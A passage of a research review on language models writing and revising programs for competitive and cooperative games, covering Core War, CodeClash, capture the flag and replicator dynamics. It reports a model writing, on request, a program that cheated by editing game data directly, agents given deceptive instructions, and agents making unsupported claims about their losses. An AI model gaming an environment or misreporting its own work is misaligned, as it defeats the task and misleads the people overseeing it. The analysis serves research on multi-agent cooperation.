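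More cleaning and less shooting are signs of more cooperation, but not of conditional cooperation, because no agent meets another agent running different code. A program that assigns more cleaners when the river is dirty might be easy to exploit, because an agent that never cleaned could collect apples while the others did the work.

Gallego ran one experiment in which a single agent used different code from the others. On request, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs that cheated by changing the game's data directly. One moved its agent straight onto apples and earned 1,000 points in Cleanup, while the nine other agents ran an optimised program. An agent running the same optimised program as the others earned 104. The experiment reveals a security flaw in the software, but it does not measure how much an agent could gain within the rules by refusing to clean.

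### Testing the stopping point

The three methods differ in what the model sees, what it tries to maximise and how much anyone knows about the stability of the result:

| | What the model sees | What the search maximises | Equilibrium test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Policy-Conditioned Policies* | Rival's current code, errors and game records | Own payoff against one frozen program, then the combined payoff when choosing the final pair | None |
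| Hennes and colleagues | Code or summaries of opponents in the pool, and scores | Payoff against a mixture of programs | An equilibrium within the pool, and matches against fixed outside opponents |
| Gallego | The shared program and its reward, with or without social measures | Average reward when all agents run the same program | None |

A direct test would be to freeze the final programs, let one player run a new, longer search for a better reply, and measure how much that player gains. Any gain would show that the programs were not in equilibrium. If the search found no gain, a better reply might still exist, though a more thorough search would make that less likely.

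*Policy-Conditioned Policies* already includes the necessary search procedure, which could be run once more for each player on the final pair of programs. Hennes and colleagues could search for a reply to their final mixture, and any average gain above zero would be a lower bound on how much an opponent could exploit it. For Gallego's games, the test would keep nine copies of the shared program and optimise the tenth agent's program for that agent alone. In Cleanup, this would measure how much an agent could gain by letting others do the cleaning. If the nine copies could also read the tenth agent's code during play, the same test would show whether they could make free-riding unprofitable.

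## Code that beats one opponent and code that beats many

Three projects from 2025 and 2026 had language models revise programs for contests with a winner and a loser. The programs fought inside a simulated computer, competed in tournaments of several programming games, or played capture the flag. The researchers tested some of the programs against opponents that had played no part in their development, so the results show whether a program that beats one opponent also beats others, though they provide no direct evidence about cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report a test against new opponents for their repeated games.

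### Core War

In Core War, a game from 1984, programs called warriors fight in the memory of a simulated computer. The memory is a ring of typically 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The simulator puts the warriors at random positions and executes one instruction from each in turn. A warrior starts with a single process (a point in memory where it is executing instructions) and can start more. A process ends when it reaches an instruction called DAT, and the last warrior with a running process wins.

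Warriors can overwrite any cell, including those that hold their rival's code. Some scatter DATs through memory like bombs. Others copy themselves to many places, or scan memory for the rival before attacking. Scanning is a crude form of run-time reading, used to find the rival rather than predict what it will do. No strategy is best against all the others, and three warriors can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

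### Evolving a warrior against all its predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War to study programs that evolve against a growing set of rivals. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Biologists compare her to species that must keep evolving because their competitors do.

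The algorithm starts with one warrior, w₀. In round 1 it searches for a warrior w₁ that does well against w₀, in round 2 for a warrior w₂ that does well against both, and so on:

wₜ = the warrior w that maximises the expected value of Fitness(w; {w₀, …, wₜ₋₁}).

Digital Red Queen keeps earlier champions unchanged and puts them all into the same battle. The response-oracle methods described above also keep old programs, but they calculate an equilibrium mixture of them.

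A warrior earns fitness by surviving and by outliving its rivals. A battle between N warriors distributes N units of fitness evenly over time, and the warriors still alive at each step split that step's share equally. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, each earns half a unit in the first half and the survivor earns a full unit in the second, for a final score of 1.5 to 0.5. Each evaluation averages 20 battles with different starting positions.

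Within a round, the algorithm uses a quality-diversity search called MAP-Elites, which looks for good programs of many different types. It sorts warriors into a grid by the number of processes they start and the amount of memory they use, and keeps only the best warrior in each square. It then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a warrior from the grid at random.
2. Have a language model modify it.
3. Measure the new warrior's fitness and find its square.
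4. Keep it if the square is empty or if it beats the fitness of the warrior already there.

A mediocre warrior of an unusual type can therefore survive and later lead to a good one. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single square, the search found clearly weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

The language model, GPT-4.1 mini, only supplies the modifications. Its prompt contains a manual for the programming language, the warrior to modify and an instruction to improve it. The prompt doesn't include the rivals' code or any battle results. In later rounds of a run, the grid starts with the earlier champions, which are also the rivals, so the model may be editing a rival or a rival's descendant without any indication of this in the prompt.

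### Specialists from a single round

In the first experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people, with 1,000 search steps per round. Together, the evolved warriors defeated or tied with 283 of the human ones (96.3%) and defeated 89.1%. The average evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9%. The warriors GPT-4.1 mini wrote without any search did far worse, defeating 1.7% on average.

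Kumar and colleagues conclude that the evolved warriors are brittle and probably overfit to their training opponents. The contrast between 96.3% and 27.9% is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because 294 programs would together succeed against almost every opponent even if none had specialised. If each program succeeded against a random 28% of opponents, the chance that all 294 would fail against a given opponent would be 0.72²⁹⁴, which is practically zero.

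A more informative figure would be how often a warrior succeeds against the opponent it evolved to beat. This rate can't exceed 96.3%, because each of these successes also counts towards the collective total. If it is close to 96.3%, the warriors are highly specialised, and if it is nearer 40%, they are mostly just weak.

The search in this experiment didn't start from the human warriors, so the model never saw its target's code. Any specialisation must have come from selection, which kept the modifications that worked against that target. A program can therefore become specialised against an opponent even if its author never reads the opponent's code.

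### More general warriors over many rounds

In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human warriors and let each continue for many rounds. They measured a champion's generality as the share of 317 human warriors that it defeated or tied with in one-on-one battles. Average generality rose over the rounds, but the paper shows this only in a plot and doesn't list the values. One champion defeated 80.1% of the human warriors and defeated or tied with 84.5%, but the researchers chose it as an example of a strong warrior, so it doesn't represent the average.

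Generality also rose when each new warrior had to beat only the previous champion, so it is unclear how much the variety of rivals contributed. Every round starts from all the earlier champions, so a champion from round 10 is the product of ten searches and may be more general partly because of the additional search. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by spending the same number of search steps on a single fixed rival.

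A longer memory had a clearer effect on cycles of three warriors, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. There were 77% fewer of these cycles when each warrior faced up to ten previous champions instead of only the latest. Keeping old opponents limits cycling here for the same reason as in the response-oracle methods.

Champions from different runs also behaved more alike as the rounds went on. Kumar and colleagues measured each champion's behaviour by its fitness against each of the 317 human warriors. The champions' source code stayed about as varied between runs. They measured this with a text embedding, which represents similar texts as similar lists of numbers.

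The convergence in behaviour is weak and appears only in averages over many runs. It is also a convergence in results, so two warriors that defeat nearly everyone will have similar profiles even if one scatters bombs and the other copies itself. Part of the convergence may therefore reflect that the champions won more often. The warriors that started many processes tended to perform best, which is some evidence of a shared method. An opponent has to stop all of these processes to win.

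### CodeClash and the visible-code test

GPT-4.1 mini had no control over the search in Core War. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) gives models much more control. Each model works as a coding agent with its own directory of files. In every round it can take up to 30 actions, such as reading files, running tests and editing its program. The programs then compete, and each agent receives the match records. Any other information from earlier rounds is lost unless the agent saved notes in its directory.

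In the main experiment, eight models played each other in six games, including Core War, poker and a grid game called Halite. In each game, every pair played ten 15-round tournaments, for a total of 25,200 rounds. Agents couldn't see each other's code. The 2026 revision of the paper covers only models from 2025, so its results may understate what newer models can do.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues let three of the models read their rival's code. Each pair again played ten tournaments of 15 rounds. Before editing its program, each agent received a copy of its rival's code from the previous round. This between-round reading was optional. The table shows the share of rounds each model won, the difference in percentage points from the usual setting, and how often the model opened its rival's code.

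| Model | Rounds won | Difference | Rounds in which it opened the rival's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | +7.8 | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2% | −1.8 | 99.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.7% | −5.5 | 52.9% |

The model that inspected its rival's code least often gained the most, so Yang and colleagues infer that frequent inspection does not necessarily give a model an advantage.

It is unclear which game the models played, because Yang and colleagues name Core War in the main text and Halite in the appendix. The results fit Halite better. According to the Core War ratings from the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should win about 93% of its tournaments against GPT-5. But GPT-5 was ahead in the visible-code test, and the differences in the table imply that it also led without visible code, by 66.8% to 55.0%. GPT-5 has the higher Halite rating of the two.

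The three differences are also not independent, because when one model wins a round, another loses it. A gain for GPT-5 therefore has to appear as a loss for the other two. GPT-5 might have benefited from reading its rivals' code, or its rivals might have written worse programs because they spent some of their 30 actions reading. A test in which only one player sees the other's code could distinguish these effects.

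Chance could also explain the differences. GPT-5 played 300 rounds in this test, but in only 20 tournaments, and a program that wins one round usually wins the next too. If the winner of each tournament won nearly all of its rounds, a difference of ten percentage points between two sets of 20 tournaments would not be unusual.

The number of times a model opens a file is a poor measure of how much the file helps it. GPT-5 looked at its rival's code in about two of a tournament's 15 rounds, less often in the middle than towards the end, but it could save what it found for the remaining rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have opened the files as a routine step. The test therefore shows that a model can read its rival's code in almost every round without winning more, but it doesn't show that the code was useless to GPT-5.

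### Losing streaks and wrong diagnoses

A model writing a program to beat a particular rival has to find out why it is losing. In the main CodeClash experiment, models that lost a round usually lost the next one too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss. OpenAI's o3 won 65% of all rounds and 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won less than 15% of the time, and every other model won less than 10%.

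Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can't reconsider a failed strategy, but a model that has just lost a round is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. For example, a model that never changes its program could win every round against 60% of its opponents and a quarter of its rounds against the rest. It would win 70% of all rounds but only 25% of those after a loss, because it loses only to the stronger opponents. A fairer measure would compare the model's win rate after a loss with its usual win rate against the same opponent in the same game.

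Yang and colleagues found more direct evidence of poor diagnosis when they had GPT-5 read the records of the editing sessions and judge whether anything the agent had seen could justify its changes. For every model except the two Claude Sonnets, the changes had no such basis in more than 65% of rounds, and for o3 in almost 80%. In more than 17% of rounds overall, and in 46% of those in BattleSnake, a survival game on a grid, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made unsupported claims about why it had lost. Agents often drew such conclusions from the opening lines of a match record, which didn't include the decisive moment. Three of the researchers also checked 100 sessions, and their majority verdict matched GPT-5's in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the question.

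Many agents also submitted changes without testing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 20%.

A change made without evidence can still be good, and o3 had the third-highest rating overall. A programmer can use general knowledge of the game to improve a program without studying the opponent, and such improvements should help against many rivals. The results suggest that much of the revision in CodeClash was of this kind, and that the models often failed to write opponent-specific code even when they had the records to do it.

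A model can fail to beat even a single opponent that never changes, which is the simplest kind of target. In RobotRumble, a game between teams of robots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played ten tournaments against `gigachad`, a strong program written by a person and kept the same throughout. Claude lost all 150 rounds and did not win any of the 37,500 individual games.

### Different code, similar results

In CodeClash, the programs that a model wrote in separate tournaments against the same opponent became less similar over time. Yang and colleagues took a model's programs from the same round of ten BattleSnake tournaments and compared them with a text-matching tool that gives identical texts a score of 1. GPT-5's programs had an average similarity of 0.41 after the first round and 0.16 after the fifteenth.

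This is consistent with the convergence in Core War, because a program's text and behaviour can change independently. Two programs can both play tit-for-tat with hardly a line in common, and changing a single number can make a good warrior useless. Kumar and colleagues found convergence only in the warriors' results against human opponents. Yang and colleagues did not compare their BattleSnake programs in this way, so the programs in CodeClash might have become more or less alike in how they play.

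The programs' text became less similar over time in CodeClash but stayed about equally varied in Core War. This may be because CodeClash agents begin a tournament with the same starter files, so their programs share a lot of text at first and less with each edit. The 96 Core War runs began from 96 different warriors, which had little text in common. The difference may also come from how the text was measured, since an embedding may treat two differently worded programs as similar when a text-matching tool does not.

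In open-source games, models that converge on the same behaviour but write different code for it would still fail CliqueBot's test for identical text.

### Fixed and changing opponents in capture the flag

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and changing opponents more directly. In its game, two teams of three boats play capture the flag, and a single program controls all three boats on a team. A language model receives the program and its results against each opponent, then rewrites the whole program, which is 500 to 1,700 lines long.

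Their system, FAMOU, differs in three ways from two existing systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, which keep the same opponents throughout:

- It adds each new champion to the pool of opponents.
- It doubles the weight of the opponent that the champion does worst against. If five opponents each have a weight of 20%, the hardest one rises to 40% and the others fall to 15%.
- It checks promising programs in 20 games per opponent, because a ranking based on three games turned out to be almost unrelated to one based on 20 to 40.

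Each system ran three times with each of two language models, for 400 iterations per run. Li and colleagues then tested the programs against five opponents used in training and five held out from it. The table shows average win rates in per cent. The paper does not state some of the rates against training opponents directly, but they follow from the overall and held-out rates because each group contains half of the opponents.

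| System and language model | Training opponents | Held-out opponents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAMOU, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3 | 61.7 | 12.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 34.2 | 43.8 |
| OpenEvolve, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.8 | 31.2 | 37.6 |
| FAMOU, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6 | 53.0 | 24.6 |
| ShinkaEvolve, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.3 | 33.5 | 18.8 |
| OpenEvolve, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.2 | 26.2 | 19.0 |

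With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve's programs did slightly better than FAMOU's against the training opponents but won only about half as often as FAMOU's against the held-out ones. Testing only against the training opponents would therefore have led to choosing the wrong system. A FAMOU program also succeeded against opponents from outside the researchers' own tests, placing first in one part of a 2026 competition and third in another.

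With Gemini, FAMOU's programs again had the highest win rate against held-out opponents. They did even better against the opponents they had trained on, and this gap was larger than for any other method. Li and colleagues suggest that changing opponents reduces overfitting, but only the DeepSeek results support this.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of changing opponents, since FAMOU has two other new features and played more games per iteration. Li and colleagues tested the system with Gemini, removing one feature at a time, and used a score that combines win rate and winning margin against all ten opponents. The full system scored 0.521. Without new champions in the pool it scored 0.450, and without the 20-game checks 0.385, which is lower than the 0.432 it scored without any of the three features. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results are only suggestive. Reliable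 testing may have mattered at least as much as changing opponents, perhaps because the other two features do harm when they respond to a lucky result.

### A measure of specialisation

Like the last column of the table, a single number can express the result of the test for opponent-specific code described earlier. Let s(p, r) be the score of program p against the rival r it was written for, and let H be a set of held-out rivals. The specialisation of p is

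S(p) = s(p, r) − the average of s(p, h) over all rivals h in H.

To correct S(p) for the difficulty of the rivals, we subtract S(c), where c is a control program written without knowledge of r. In the capture-the-flag study, all six sets of programs faced the same ten opponents, so the opponents' difficulty cancels out when we compare two rows. With DeepSeek, ShinkaEvolve's programs were 31.2 points more specialised than FAMOU's.

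The measure also works for games in which programs can cooperate. Suppose a model reads CliqueBot's code and replies with an exact copy, and tit-for-tat serves as the control. In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma they score:

| Program | Against CliqueBot | Against tit-for-tat | Against DefectBot | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of CliqueBot | 30 | 14 | 10 | 30 − 12 = 18 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 30 | 9 | 9 − 19.5 = −10.5 |

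The copy has a corrected specialisation of 28.5 points even though it cooperates fully with the rival it was written for, so a high value doesn't imply exploitation. Programs with low values can also be exploitative, since a simple rule like the one in the deceptive agent's Coin Game program can exploit many different players.

The corrected value also depends on which rivals are held out. If the set above included CooperateBot, against which the copy of CliqueBot scores 50 points, the value would fall from 28.5 to about 19.3. Researchers should therefore report scores against individual rivals along with the average.

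An experiment with several runs already contains the programs needed to test whether code is specialised to the opponent it developed against. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times. Playing each of one side's ten final programs against each of the other side's would give 100 matches, ten of them between programs that developed together. The average score in those ten matches minus the average in the other 90 would measure specialisation without a separate control, because each program has equal weight in both averages. The same calculation would work for the 294 single-round warriors in Core War, using the battles that Kumar and colleagues have already run.

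In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's case, a small difference could still mean either that the programs are general or that the ten rivals are so similar that a program written for one works against all of them. The second explanation is a real possibility because Kimi K2 wrote every program, so the test should also include rivals written by other models and by people.

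## Selection by payoff in populations of model-written programs

Tests against new opponents usually give each opponent the same weight. In a population, a program's success depends mostly on how it does against common opponents, which change as successful programs spread. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner studied this process with replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory in which types that earn more than the population average grow in share. They conclude that language model agents "converge to approximate program equilibria". But the types in their model are the three instructions, not individual programs, which limits what the results can show about program equilibrium.

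### The replicator equation

In a large population, let xᵢ be the share of type i and Aᵢⱼ the average payoff of type i against type j. The share of type i then changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

The term (Ax)ᵢ, the sum of Aᵢⱼxⱼ over all types j, is type i's average payoff against a randomly chosen opponent. The term xᵀAx is the average payoff of the whole population. The difference (Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx is positive when type i earns more than average, so its share grows, and negative when it earns less, so its share shrinks. The factor xᵢ in front of the brackets makes the change proportional to the type's current share, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero.

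How the population changes depends only on differences in payoff, so adding one point to every entry of the payoff matrix A has no effect. Doubling every entry only makes the population change twice as fast.

### Tit-for-tat and CliqueBot among defectors

In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the program on the left earns these points against the program at the top:

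| | Tit-for-tat | CliqueBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| CliqueBot | 14 | 30 | 10 |
| DefectBot | 14 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose a population contains only tit-for-tat, with share x, and DefectBot. Tit-for-tat earns 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x on average, and DefectBot earns 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat therefore grows if x is above 1/17, or about 5.9%, and dies out if x is below that. Because it cooperates in the first round, it earns one point less against DefectBot than another DefectBot would. To make up for this, it must meet other copies of tit-for-tat often enough, since it earns 16 points more against them than DefectBot does.

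Longer matches lower the threshold because the loss in the first round stays the same while the gains from cooperation add up. With n rounds, the threshold is 1/(2n − 3).

CliqueBot grows from any positive share of the population, so it has no such threshold. It recognises a defector by its code and loses nothing in the first round. With a share of x it earns 10 + 20x, while DefectBot always earns 10.

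| Share of the cooperative type | Tit-for-tat earns | DefectBot earns against this mix | CliqueBot earns | DefectBot earns against this mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.21 | 10.04 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 10.05 | 10.2 | 11 | 10 |
| 10% | 11.1 | 10.4 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 19.5 | 12 | 20 | 10 |

CliqueBot's advantage is tiny at first. In a finite population, a single CliqueBot has no copy of itself to play against, so it earns exactly what the defectors earn, and whether it spreads depends on chance.

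Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print the equation without the brackets around the difference in payoffs, as xᵢ(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx. This is probably only a misprint, because their explanation fits the correct version, but it changes the result. In the example, when tit-for-tat has a share of 10%, it earns 11.1 against a population average of 10.47, so it grows at a rate of 0.1 × (11.1 − 10.47) = 0.063. Without the brackets, the rate would be 0.1 × 11.1 − 10.47 = −9.36, so tit-for-tat would shrink although it earns more than average, and the shares would no longer add up to 1.

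### Different wordings of CliqueBot

CliqueBot does well here only because all its copies have the same text. Suppose the defectors have died out, 60% of the population uses one version of CliqueBot, and 40% uses another with different variable names. The two versions defect against each other, so programs in the larger group earn 22 points on average and those in the smaller group earn 18. The smaller group eventually dies out, although both versions follow the same rule. With ten equally common versions, each program averages 12 points, not much more than it would earn in a population of defectors.

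CliqueBot also defects against other cooperative programs, such as tit-for-tat. In a population of only these two programs, CliqueBot's share grows if it is above 16/37 (about 43%) and shrinks if it is below.

A model asked twice for a CliqueBot may well write the code differently each time. If a type consisted of the instruction "write a CliqueBot", its programs might earn close to 10 points against each other instead of 30. The type would then have almost no advantage over DefectBot.

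### Three instructions in one population

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner started with a population of Kimi K2 agents split equally among cooperative, deceptive and score-maximising instructions. For each base game, they built a three-by-three matrix of the average payoffs that agents with each instruction received against agents with the same or a different instruction. They then used the matrix in the replicator equation to track how each instruction's share of the population changed over time.

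Their settings list 50 rounds per match for the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix, compared with ten in the pairwise experiment. Longer matches make defection less attractive. In the example above, tit-for-tat's threshold would fall from 1/17 (about 6%) to 1/97 (about 1%). The settings don't include the number of programs behind each entry.

A triangular plot shows how the shares of the three instructions change. Each corner represents a population with only one instruction, points inside represent mixtures, and arrows show the direction of change. In the Coin Game, every path leads to the score-maximising corner, so the cooperative and deceptive types die out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative and deceptive corners are both stable.

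### What two stable states imply

A population with two stable states can end up in either, depending on the initial shares. For example, when tit-for-tat competes with DefectBot, tit-for-tat takes over if its initial share is above 1/17, and otherwise DefectBot does. So selection doesn't necessarily favour cooperation, even if every population converges. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't state which of the two corners their population reached in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it started with equal shares.

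Small differences in the matrix can decide this. The following payoffs per round are invented, and leave out the score-maximising type for simplicity:

| | Against cooperative agents | Against deceptive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agents | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Deceptive agents | 2.8 | 2.6 |

A population made up entirely of either type is stable, because each type earns more against itself than the other type earns against it. Cooperative agents need a share of more than two thirds to grow, so an evenly split population would become entirely deceptive, even though an entirely cooperative one would earn more. If cooperative agents earned 2.55 instead of 2.4 against deceptive ones, they would need a share of only more than one third, and the evenly split population would become entirely cooperative. With few runs behind each matrix entry, a difference of 0.15 could be due to chance. The researchers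 could check this by repeatedly resampling their runs, rebuilding the matrix each time, and counting how often the same single-type populations remain stable.

The stability of the cooperative corner also implies that, by the measure used here, neither deceptive nor score-maximising agents exploited cooperative agents on average, though some individual programs may have. In a population that is almost entirely cooperative, a rare deceptive agent meets almost only cooperative agents. If it earned more against them than they earn against each other, its type would grow and the corner would not be stable. Cooperative agents can average at most 3 points per round against each other, so deceptive agents must have averaged no more than 3 against them. The same is true of score-maximising agents.

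The deceptive corner is harder to interpret because it is named for the agents' instruction, not for what their programs do. Two agents with permission to deceive might both submit tit-for-tat and earn as much as cooperative agents. The average payoff in that corner would show how much its programs cooperate, but the researchers don't list the matrix values.

### Why the two games might differ

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner again explain the difference by noting that tit-for-tat is effective and easy to write, while the Coin Game requires harder spatial reasoning.

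This could explain why the cooperative corner is stable in only one of the two games, but not why the deceptive corner is stable as well. Tit-for-tat is also available to every type, and in the pairwise experiment the models mostly settled on variants of it. If all three types had written the same program, their payoffs would have been equal and none would have grown. The differences must come from something else that the instructions changed, or from chance.

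The Coin Game may also give a program too little information to retaliate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the history records whether the rival defected. A Coin Game program receives the current board and a history for each player, but if these histories contain only moves and not the coins' earlier positions, it can't easily determine whether its rival took one of its coins. Reciprocity would then be difficult even for a model with excellent spatial reasoning. To test this, an experimenter could give every program a count of the coins each player has taken from the other. If the cooperative corner then became stable, the missing information would be a likely reason for the difference.

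Comparing the matrix entry for score-maximising agents playing each other with the entry for cooperative agents playing each other would help to show whether the score-maximising agents won the Coin Game by taking their rivals' coins or by moving more efficiently. If the score-maximising agents score lower, selection has reduced the population's average score, as it does when defectors take over in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If they score higher, the instruction to maximise score may simply produce better players. In the pairwise experiment, all types generally scored highest against cooperative agents, so the score-maximising agents' scores probably fell somewhat as cooperative agents disappeared.

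### An equilibrium of instructions, not of programs

*Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), a survey of methods for analysing games through simulation, gives the usual definition of an approximate equilibrium. A player's regret is the most they could gain by switching strategies while the other players keep theirs. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player's regret is greater than ε. Calling a pair of programs an approximate program equilibrium therefore requires knowing ε and considering every program either player could have submitted instead.

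The replicator analysis compares each instruction with only two alternatives. A stable corner means that neither alternative would earn more, on average, against that population. This is useful to anyone choosing among the three instructions for an agent. It also bears on whether competition would push agents towards deception, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ask at the start of their analysis. But it doesn't show that any particular program is a good reply to any other.

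For example, suppose the cooperative instruction produced only CooperateBots and the other two produced only tit-for-tat programs. All the programs would cooperate and earn 30 points in ten rounds, so no instruction would have an advantage. But a DefectBot submitted to a population of CooperateBots would earn 50.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on which programs are available. In each row, the whole population uses one program, and no other program in the set earns more against it.

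| Programs in the set | Program everyone uses | Best reply among all programs | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot, tit-for-tat | CooperateBot | DefectBot, 50 points | 20 |
| Tit-for-tat, DefectBot | Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat with a defection in the last round, 32 points | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat, DefectBot | DefectBot | DefectBot, 10 points | 0 |
| CliqueBot, DefectBot | CliqueBot | CliqueBot, 30 points | 0 |

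A restricted game allows only some of the full game's strategies. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) warns that an equilibrium of a restricted game can have large regret in the full game. In one constructed example, the equilibrium has more regret in the full game than any other combination of the restricted game's strategies. Duclaux and colleagues likewise note that once all the defectors are gone, selection doesn't distinguish CooperateBot from more robust cooperators, even though defectors could invade a population of CooperateBots.

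The payoff matrix also stays fixed while the population changes. In the pairwise experiment, models reacted to their opponents' programs, so a cooperative agent surrounded by deceptive ones might learn to write a more defensive program, which would change its payoffs. In the replicator model, its average payoff against deceptive agents is the same whether they make up 1% or 99% of the population. The results therefore describe selection among instructions whose programs do not adapt to the changing population.

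### What newcomers can do to a stable population

In the replicator equation, a type that starts with a share of zero can never appear. The equation therefore leaves out newcomers, even though they can undermine a population that otherwise looks stable. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) describes how this can happen to tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperators earn the same as tit-for-tat players when everyone cooperates, so their share can rise by chance. It rises more reliably if keeping track of the rival's moves lowers a player's payoff. As their share rises, the population becomes easier to exploit.

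With the payoffs used here, a rare DefectBot earns 50 points against CooperateBot and 14 against tit-for-tat, while the other programs each earn 30. If CooperateBots make up a share y of the population, DefectBot earns an average of 14 + 36y, so it can spread when y exceeds 4/9, or about 44%.

A newcomer that defects in the last round can spread without CooperateBots. It earns more than tit-for-tat does, whether the opponent is tit-for-tat or another copy of the newcomer, so it grows from any positive share of the population and takes over. A program that defects one round earlier can then replace it in the same way. Selection thus leads to the same decline into constant defection as repeated best replies, provided that programs that defect earlier keep appearing.

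According to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), Boyd and Lorberbaum showed that no pure strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is evolutionarily stable if different kinds of newcomers can appear. One reason is that some newcomers play just like the residents as long as everyone cooperates, so selection can't remove them. CliqueBot avoids this by defecting against every newcomer, including those that would have cooperated. But the 2023 paper shows that mutation, which introduces newcomers, promotes cooperation when the game repeats indefinitely.

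### The missing search for a better program

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge several limits besides the models' possible familiarity with published strategies. They studied only two two-player games, and they gave programs perfect access to their rivals' code, which real agents may not have. They also didn't formally verify any of the programs. They don't mention that new programs can't enter the population, but for future work they propose treating their matches as a restricted game and using policy-space response oracles to train better agents. The claim of an approximate equilibrium requires this kind of search for new programs.

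The test for best-response searches, which freezes the final programs and looks for a better reply, also works for a population. A language model would read the programs written under the surviving instruction and search for one that earns more on average against them than they earn against each other. The experimenter would then add that program to the population with a small share, recalculate the matrix, and run the dynamics again.

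Hennes and colleagues already use a loop of this kind, but only in zero-sum games, so their results don't show whether cooperation would last in such a loop. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of these methods, notes that estimates of regret become more accurate as the search for best responses improves.

This check doesn't require a language model for many of the programs from the pairwise experiment. If a program uses neither random numbers nor its rival's code, its moves depend only on the history of play. A rival can play ten rounds in 1,024 ways, so a computer can try them all and find the best possible score. The difference between that score and the actual rival's score is the rival's exact regret. Most programs had largely stopped reading their rivals' code after the first meta-round, so this method could provide the missing value of ε for many of the final pairs. A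 50-round match has about 10¹⁵ possible sequences, too many to try, but testing programs against a short list of known threats, such as DefectBot and tit-for-tat with a late defection, would still reveal the most obvious weaknesses.

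## How much cooperation depends on seeing the rival's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave every program its rival's source code, so their experiments can't show how much of the cooperation depended on that access. Other researchers have studied populations of programs that receive only past moves, and one group has varied how much information hand-written programs get about each other.

### Populations that see only moves

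Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt asked for an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The models wrote in plain English, and ChatGPT-4o turned each strategy into Python. The researchers collected 25 programs per attitude for each of three prompt styles:

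- Default, which explained the game and asked for a strategy;
- Refine, which also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy;
- Prose, which first described the dilemma as a real situation, such as trade talks.

Each match lasted 1,000 rounds, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In half of the experiments, each move had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, which the researchers call noise.

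They then let the attitudes compete in a Moran process, a model of selection in a small population where chance plays a large part:

1. Twelve players each start with one attitude.
2. Every player meets every other. For each match, a player draws one of the 25 programs for its attitude at random.
3. The process picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its total payoff. The copy replaces a randomly chosen player.
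4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until all twelve players have the same attitude.

If all three attitudes earned the same, each one's chance of taking over would equal its initial share of the players. With four players of each attitude, that chance is one third.

In 100 runs from this balanced start, with the Default prompt and no noise, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive attitude took over in 14% of runs, the cooperative one in 53% and the neutral one in 33%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the figures were 4%, 49% and 47%. Cooperative and neutral programs both opened with cooperation, broadly followed tit-for-tat, and cooperated with each other in almost every round. So 86% of ChatGPT-4o's populations and 96% of Claude's ended up cooperating almost all the time, without any program reading another's code.

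Whether ChatGPT-4o's cooperative programs cooperated depended on their rivals' moves. They cooperated in all rounds with each other but in only 37% of rounds with aggressive programs.

The result also depended on the starting population. When eight of the twelve players were aggressive, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive attitude took over in 66% of runs, about what chance alone would produce. This is because, under the published payoffs, aggressive and cooperative players in that population both average 1.94 points per round. Aggressive players earn less against cooperators than cooperators earn against each other, but they earn more against the aggressive majority (1.81 points, compared with 1.55 for cooperators). In the same starting population, Claude's aggressive programs average only 1.51 points and its cooperative ones 1.84, and the aggressive attitude took over in only 36% of runs.

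### Newer models and noisy matches

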